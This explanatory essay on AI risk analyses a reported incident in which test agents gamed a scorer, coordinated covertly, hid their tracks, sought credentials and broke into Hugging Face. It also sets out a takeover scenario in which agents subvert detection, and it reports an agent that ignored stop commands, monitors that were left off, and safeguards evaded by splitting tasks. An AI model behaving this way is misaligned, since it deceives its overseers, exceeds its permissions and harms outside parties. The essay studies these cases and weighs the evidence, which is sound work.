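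Some of the figures are therefore more reliable than others. The number of messages comes from stored records, and the investigators checked a random sample of messages against the transcripts. The table of motives depends on one AI system's interpretation of what other systems wrote, and nobody had time to review the labels carefully.

### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to hard power

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what kind of event this was. Cotra sees a large step towards takeover, OpenAI sees cheating that its training had encouraged, many security engineers see a badly built test environment, and the journalist Eoin Higgins thinks the industry inflated the story.

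In an essay the same week, Cotra, speaking only for herself, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent altered a test or opened a file of answers. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted any one of them, and covered their tracks. She thought another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expected leading models to be capable of this in about six months, by early 2027.

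In her takeover scenario, the hidden agents would then interfere with the company's systems meant to detect them. The company would notice nothing and keep building more capable models, which the agents would recruit and try to align with their own aims. As staff handed more of their work to the models, the group would gain control of the company and the development of its future models. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the group could seize hard power.

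Readers raised several doubts. One asked how the agents would overpower people, listed possibilities such as a robot coup or the use of biological or nuclear weapons, and thought most were out of reach in six months. Cotra added explanation to the essay, and her six months apply only to the first step. Another reader asked why OpenAI could not run such tests on isolated machines. A third suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their task, and that communicating and hiding information turned out to help.

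The last suggestion is probably right about motive, but it counts against Cotra less than it may seem to. Two-thirds of the agents in the table looked for infrastructure or credentials that their task didn't call for, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. The incident also weakens an objection to her account of Magma, that a system which cares only about its present task gains little from a long conspiracy. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A project can evidently outlast all its members, even if each has only a short task.

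The later steps in Cotra's path have much less support. The path requires agents that hide from people for months and want something that will still matter after the test, whereas the agents in this incident focused on a scorer. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Cotra's percentage also lacks a scale, because nobody knows how to compare the step from editing a test file to attacking another company with the step from there to commanding an army. The second step is plausibly much larger.

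### Cheating that training rewarded

OpenAI puts reward hacking first among the causes. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. It also blames the model's persistence on impossible tasks, the unauthorised messages, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It believes the messages began when agents that had learned to cooperate in approved exercises kept doing so in settings where they should have worked alone. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

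This account fits the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, and the experiments in which models that had learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways. However, OpenAI claims only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed", and the independent investigators did not examine training. Reward hacking alone also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing in order to help the others. They did so partly because many of them believed they were already disqualified and had little to lose. They may also have taken on other agents' goals, but that would go beyond cheating on their own tests.

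OpenAI and Cotra mostly agree about the cause, since her 2022 argument also starts with reward hacking. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that its models could now cause a loss of control, but it says much less than she does about where this might lead.

### Doors that OpenAI left open

Horatau finds the incident rather ordinary. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents access to one shared service that was connected to the internet. Engineers who build isolated environments normally assume that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and alarms. OpenAI also cleaned up poorly after the earlier intrusion, and the agents that broke into its research computers on 19 July used material left behind from it.

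Others had reached a similar judgement before the August reports. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits calling the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The agents also got into four accounts on other services, and *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer as saying that "the front door was left open".

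OpenAI has since conceded much of this. It already used automated monitors to read many of its models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods of control would have been enough, though OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its monitoring.

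A weak enclosure let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A few agents also refused to join the attack, although they had the same opportunities as the rest. Horatau writes that nearly everything OpenAI reported as a capability depended on both the model and its environment, which is more accurate than his title.

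### Whether the industry inflated the story

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that journalists and researchers accepted a version of events that flattered AI companies. He objects to commentators who described the agents as forming "civilizations". He maintains that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do" and followed a logical path out of a poorly restricted environment.

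The investigation contradicts Higgins about the instructions. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, their instructions permitted them to use only the specified flaw, and many of them wrote that they were going beyond what they were asked to do. The findings that come closest to supporting him are that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some other settings, and that they may have treated requests on the board as orders, though those requests came from other agents.

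He is more convincing about the limits of the evidence, because OpenAI chose the dates and the investigators did not assess its safeguards. OpenAI also had something to gain from the story. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Klonick similarly complained that the apology also advertised a model powerful enough to hack a company by accident. She worries that lawmakers will respond with emergency off-switches instead of requiring companies to report incidents, submit to audits and pay for the damage they cause.

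But Hugging Face discovered the attack independently and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, so the evidence that it happened does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. OpenAI's August account would also be an odd advertisement, since it describes warnings that the company missed, agents that ignored one another's requests to pause, and days of effort that did not improve any score.

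### An accident, misalignment and a loss of control

Most of the terms defined at the start can be tested on this case.

| Term | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No | No person used the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| Accident | Yes | Nobody at OpenAI intended the harm |
| Incompetence | In part | The agents hacked skilfully but misunderstood how OpenAI scored them |
| Misalignment | Yes | They pursued a passing score by means their instructions ruled out |
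| Loss of control | Yes, for a time | OpenAI's first repair did not stop the behaviour, and for days it did not know what the agents were doing |
| Takeover | No | The agents wanted a test score, and OpenAI could still shut them down |

Loss of control is the most debatable entry. OpenAI could have switched off the tests at any time, and did so once it understood them, so it lacked knowledge more than power. Control had plainly failed under Uuk and colleagues' broad definition, though the loss was probably only "bounded", since OpenAI could reverse it. The incident would not count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition.

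Anthropic has disclosed four milder incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests that accidentally gave them internet access. Each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. But it judged that the models had been reckless and had too readily explained away signs that their surroundings were real.

An event could be both an accident and a takeover, because "accident" refers to what people intended and "takeover" to who ends up with power. If misaligned agents ever took control against everyone's wishes, that would be both. People who regard takeover as science fiction often treat the two as separate and say that the real danger is accidents. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, quoted in Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, made a similar distinction when he called the break-in "fundamentally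 different from an AI deciding to rebel". He is right about the motive, but the Hugging Face agents did not need to want power to take access that nobody had given them.

Greater ability could have made the incident worse or better, depending on which abilities improved. Agents that were better at hacking could have done more damage. Agents that better understood how OpenAI scored the test could have submitted their flags on the first night, which would still have been cheating but would have left them no reason to attack Hugging Face.

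## Records of harm from AI systems in use

Investigators learned an unusual amount about the break-in at Hugging Face. For most AI incidents, the only record is a few news articles, but there are now enough incidents that several organisations count them. Those counts are the most direct evidence of how AI has hurt people so far.

### Three counts of different things

The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms from AI systems in use, so that people can learn from them as they do from aviation accidents. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before giving the incident a number. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number was 1,828. Booth (2026), a reporter at Time, describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Reported incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024.

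The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times larger. It collects entries automatically from the news and listed about 19,565 in early December 2026, some 630 more than three weeks earlier. But the total includes both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December were hazards. One of these was a warning by Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction, so the total can rise when someone predicts a catastrophe.

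A third collection, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. Its entries are risks, rather than events, that experts thought worth writing down, so a risk can appear in dozens of frameworks without ever having harmed anyone.

### Who or what caused the harm

The AI Incident Database publishes a breakdown by cause for 988 of its older incidents.

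| Question | Answer | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main cause? | An AI system | 699 | 71% |
| | A human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other or unclear | 8 | 1% |
| Did someone or something intend the result? | No | 560 | 57% |
| | Yes | 416 | 42% |
| | Other or unclear | 12 | 1% |

The first row counts incidents in which the harm came from a system's decisions or output, which does not show that the system had aims of its own. The most common specific problem, with 253 incidents, was that a system lacked the ability or robustness for its task. Those incidents belong to a group of 261 system failures, which leaves at most eight for everything else in the group, including systems that pursued their own goals against people's wishes.

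Human misuse accounts for a larger share of incidents in more recent figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents from the same database, attributed 35 percent of all incidents and 57 percent of those from 2025 to malicious actors. Most of these cases were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The initiative also found that from 2021 to 2025, the share of incidents due to lack of capability fell while the share that people caused on purpose rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

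A fall in the share of incidents caused by system failures doesn't show that AI products have become more reliable, because the number of failures may not have changed. If systems fail 40 times a year and frauds increase from 20 to 160, failures drop from two-thirds of the total to one-fifth, although they harm just as many people.

The tracker uses language models to classify incidents because there are too many reports for people to read. To check the models, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had two experts independently classify ten incidents (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The experts' agreement on the severity of harm scored only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the verdicts the experts reached after discussion at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low standard. The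 models did best at classifying causes, so the split by cause is probably more reliable than any ranking by severity.

### What gets reported

The editors' choices affect the counts too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25). Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concerned Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports about the election and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

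Incidents can also be added years after they happen. One of the 148 concerns Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland allegedly arrested by mistake in 2021 after relying on a face recognition match. The number of entries added in three months therefore doesn't measure the harm that occurred in those months, and part of the increase from the 108 that Atherton reported for the previous winter may reflect more thorough searching.

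Much of the harm from AI systems is never reported. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. Victims often can't report the harm themselves, because someone whose loan application is rejected by a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved. Slow changes are even harder to record. If people gradually lost influence over their government, there might be no single event to record as an incident.

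Each incident also counts once, however much harm it caused. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which counts as one incident. A graduation ceremony in Arizona where a name-reading system skipped some graduates also counts as one. In one sample of 100 incidents classified in the AI Incident Database, eight had recorded deaths.

### Invented court cases

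Courts keep unusually good records of AI fabrication, because judges write down their decisions and opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's sources. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" he wrote. By November 2026 courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

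That figure comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It exceeds the number of incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database, which shows how much a general collection can miss. Even Charlotin's total includes only cases in which a court addressed the problem in a decision. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October.

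Most of the decisions that Charlotin has collected involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They can lose a case they might have won because they cited an invented precedent. The chatbot's error is a failure of competence, since no one has identified an unintended goal that making up a court ruling serves. But the harm also depends on someone filing the ruling without looking it up, so better checking would prevent it even if chatbots never improved.

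We can't tell from the total whether chatbots are getting worse at law. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If more people use a tool, the number of mistakes can rise even as its answers become more accurate. Measuring the error rate would require knowing how many filings relied on AI and contained no mistakes, which courts have no reason to record.

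### An agent that would not stop

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, despite her commands to stop. In May, according to another of Atherton's entries, a user of the social network X got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens by sending it a prompt in Morse code.

Yue's agent disobeyed Yue, who needed a stop command that worked whatever the agent was doing. The trading bot obeyed a stranger and needed a way to check who was entitled to give it orders. Both cases are in the same group of eleven incidents involving agents and cybersecurity.

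Of the two cases, Yue's is closer to loss of control, though it affected only one inbox. It is weak evidence that the agent had a hidden goal, because the agent may have lost track of her command. A developer would need the agent's full log to find out, and news reports rarely include one.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

The parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026 allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking in personal conversations and failed to intervene. The AI Incident Database entry on their account lists OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Atherton's roundup has eleven more entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice.

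These are mostly allegations, and causation is hard to establish even when there is a record of the conversations. Some people who were already in danger will have used a chatbot, so we can't tell from a list of deaths how many the chatbot contributed to. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use one. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate such cases, and a company doesn't need to know the total to improve how its product responds to a child in distress.

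This was incompetence if the model missed the signs, but a familiar kind of misalignment if training had taught it to agree with users because they rate agreement highly. Cotra's story about Magma begins with a model that learns to tell its judges what they already believe. A proven case of this kind would support that first step and show that misalignment can be deadly without a takeover. It would do little to support the later steps, in which the model plans to gain power.

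### Criminals and security services

In the misuse cases, the AI often did its work well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

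A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, also used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't shut down the platform, which runs on local models.

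In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks over several sessions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since each task may look harmless on its own.

Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". It also sees only what people do with its own models, and it can't rerun an attack without AI to measure how much the AI helped. Ordinary fraud may account for more victims. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people, or around $1,400 each.

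### The outages of November 2026

People can also blame AI for harm it didn't cause. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages within days of one another. Email stopped working, bank customers faced delays and aircraft stayed on the ground for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that social media filled with jokes and conspiracy theories. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

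There were more ordinary explanations for the outages than an AI attack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade. According to the headline of a commentary listed on Fortune's *Outage* page, the FAA had known that 51 of its 138 systems were unsustainable. Entering the whole cluster in a database as an AI attack would have made the database less accurate.

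AI may still have contributed indirectly to some failures of this kind. AI tools are finding many new security flaws, companies are rushing to fix them before attackers exploit them, and hurried fixes can break things. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. It is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and it is hard to record on a form where the main cause must be either a human or an AI.

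### Systems that do not exist yet

The records can show which causes have done the most harm so far, but they are a poor guide to future harm when the technology is changing quickly. AP's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He may be wrong, but the 1,828 recorded incidents can't show that, because nearly all of them involved less capable systems.

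Even if a danger stays constant, a record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a catastrophe had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of none in ten years. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, the chance of none would be 99 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would hardly help distinguish that risk from no risk.

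People could learn more from near misses, as they do in aviation. In one near miss, Incident 1,828 in late October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Like the July break-in, this happened during a test. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes only 2 percent of recorded incidents as occurring before deployment. If dangerous behaviour tends to appear first inside AI companies, a database that relies on press reports will miss most of the early signs unless the companies publish them.

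### A thousand deaths or eight billion

People who give takeover priority often argue from expected losses, which are the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that errors and misuse of AI kill 1,000 people every year for certain, and that each year there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths a year

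With these invented figures, the expected loss from takeover is 8,000 times the loss from the certain deaths. The certain deaths would be the larger loss only if the yearly chance of takeover were below one in eight million.

Nobody measured the 0.1 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates for this reason. Some analysts who spoke to ABC News also complained that warnings of a large-scale attack by AI are usually vague and hypothetical. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any made-up probability will make it outweigh deaths that are actually happening.

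Supporters reply that treating the chance as zero is also a guess. They are right, and it is a bold guess, because dismissing the comparison requires confidence that the risk is below one in eight million a year. But this doesn't make the 0.1 percent figure any better founded. The same calculation would give 8 million expected deaths for a plague that terrorists designed with an obedient AI system, if the plague had the same chance of killing everyone. The calculation can therefore justify concern about extinction, but it doesn't show that takeover is the most likely cause. It also leaves out takeovers that kill nobody but permanently end human self-government.

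The size of a risk also doesn't settle how to spend money on it. A programme that cut the 0.1 percent chance by one-thousandth would save 8,000 lives a year in expectation, which is more than all the known deaths. If the programme didn't work, it would save none, and no one might ever find out. A rule that halved the known deaths would save 500 people a year, and the next year's figures would show whether it had worked.

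If "chiefly" refers to danger, the records therefore help answer the question, but only for systems people already use. Most of the recorded harm from those systems came from fraud and other misuse or from systems failing at their tasks, and none came from takeover. The meaning of "alignment" doesn't depend on these counts. The records contain a few leads on whether takeover is the field's hardest research problem, such as the case of Yue's agent, but they seldom include enough detail to identify the technical fault.

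## Surveys, forecasts and citation studies

Incident records can't cover systems that nobody has built yet, so people often ask AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is. One widely quoted answer, a 5 percent chance of human extinction, comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

### How likely researchers thought extinction was

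In October 2023 the survey's organizers emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk. Each respondent who was asked about extinction saw one of three wordings of the question, chosen at random.

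| Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

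The 5 percent covers more than takeover, since "future AI advances" could also cause extinction by helping a terrorist design a virus. The second wording is closer to a question about takeover, but people who saw it gave higher answers. That is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the respondents as a group did not hold one consistent set of probabilities.

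Newer figures from the same series are hard to find. AlexChalk (2025) asked for some in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". AI Impacts still listed no such results on its blog in January 2026.

### What worried them more

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Five of the scenarios each drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from more than 70 percent of respondents.

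| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Most of these are forms of misuse, and inequality is a structural risk. Two other scenarios, both involving powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, ranked lower. In the one closest to takeover, such systems gain power and reduce people's role in decisions. It ranked near the bottom, although more than 30 percent of respondents thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

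A researcher could have given these answers and still considered takeover the worst of the eleven scenarios. Grace and colleagues point out that "concern" might reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. The ratings also covered only the next thirty years, so someone who feared a takeover in 2070 would have had good reason to rate it low.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts in 2026. Their top concerns included dangers other than takeover, such as disruption of the job market, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

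AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also has some bearing on whether takeover is the field's central research problem. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable system might have the wrong goals and seek survival and resources to achieve them. Of those asked, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems, and 30 percent thought it less valuable.

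Respondents were also less sure about power-seeking than about other unexpected behaviour. About 82 percent thought it likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the eleven traits listed, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

### Why experts disagree

Researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", range from near zero to near certainty. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why they differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the AI conference NeurIPS, and about 10 percent responded. The 111 respondents included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

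Their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal to give AI the goals people would choose if they were wiser and better informed).

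| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Twenty-one percent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the name. Field's abstract is therefore wrong that only 21 percent "had heard of" it.

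People who knew these ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers both know the terms and worry about the risk. The relationship between knowledge and worry is also often weak. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

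Field's survey included a small experiment that could separate cause from effect by randomly assigning respondents one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to be reliable. This gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, though only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and one short passage is a poor substitute for years of reading.

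Even the areas of agreement are limited. While 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a risk can deserve researchers' concern even if people generally overstate it.

### Who writes papers with whom

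Researchers also reveal something about their priorities by choosing whom to work with. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They selected 6,442 papers in one field or the other from more than 100,000 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field.

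Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship rather than citations, which they considered a less direct sign of collaboration. A safety researcher who cited ethicists in every paper but never wrote with one would therefore appear to have no connection to them.

The divide is probably real but less extreme than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. But the share was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than a split between the fields. There is better evidence of a split in how few safety and ethics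 researchers could reach one another within five steps, which was 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent expected by chance.

The result also depends on what counts as safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and put work on the robustness of ordinary AI systems in a category separate from safety. Of the papers in this collection that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27 percent met Silva's narrower definition.

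Silva found that safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva argues that a field which claims to protect humanity leaves racism out of its idea of catastrophe. Part of the gap between the two fields comes from the study's definitions, because each paper could belong to only one field and research on discrimination counted as ethics. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, since a paper on misuse could easily discuss whom the misuse would hurt.

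The two communities could work separately without having conflicting aims, as heart surgeons and brain surgeons do. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", and they want the fields to share conferences and methods. Jha and colleagues think that some of the aims do compete, but they accept that patterns of separate work can't settle the question.

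Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would be a better test. It would measure both how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and how fairly it treats different groups. If training that improved one score regularly lowered the other, at least two of the aims would conflict in practice. If both scores usually rose together, researchers could pursue those aims jointly without agreeing on which mattered more.

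### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Some critics of the focus on takeover say it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

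The headlines about existential threats led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The critics would predict this drop, but it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

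The study's experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating this as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". As Roytburg and Miller describe it, the critics' complaint is mainly about limited money, talent and attention. A foundation that worries about both biased hiring software and extinction still can't spend the same money on both.

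Silva's figures come closer to measuring where the effort goes, but they don't show that safety displaced ethics either. The number of accepted papers nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, so the number of ethics papers could rise every year while falling relative to the number of safety papers. To test the complaint properly, researchers would have to track grants, jobs and laws, and estimate how these would have differed without the warnings about extinction.

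### How soon

The urgency of the takeover risk depends partly on when systems capable of it might exist. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

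Those forecasts date from April and May 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published that November, forecast much earlier dates. Its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

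That month METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster improvement on well-specified tasks also doesn't mean that AI is improving twice as fast at everything.

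Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The Institute's panel had to imagine a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An unreleased model that was very expensive to run and bad at interior design wouldn't meet that standard, but it could still be dangerous if it was good enough at hacking, persuasion and AI research. Even an accurate AGI forecast can therefore be a poor guide to when a takeover might become possible.

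Forecasters have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress in some areas that researchers can check. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that models had improved on benchmarks faster than most of its panel expected. Neither result shows that a takeover is close, because power over people depends on more than test scores, but both are reasons not to be reassured by the median expert's forecast of 2050.

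### Who answers, and how the question is put

The 85 percent of researchers who did not answer Grace and colleagues' survey might think differently from those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. People who worry about AI may also be more eager to reply. AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as researchers in general. But those who took part gave similar answers. Among them, 59 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.

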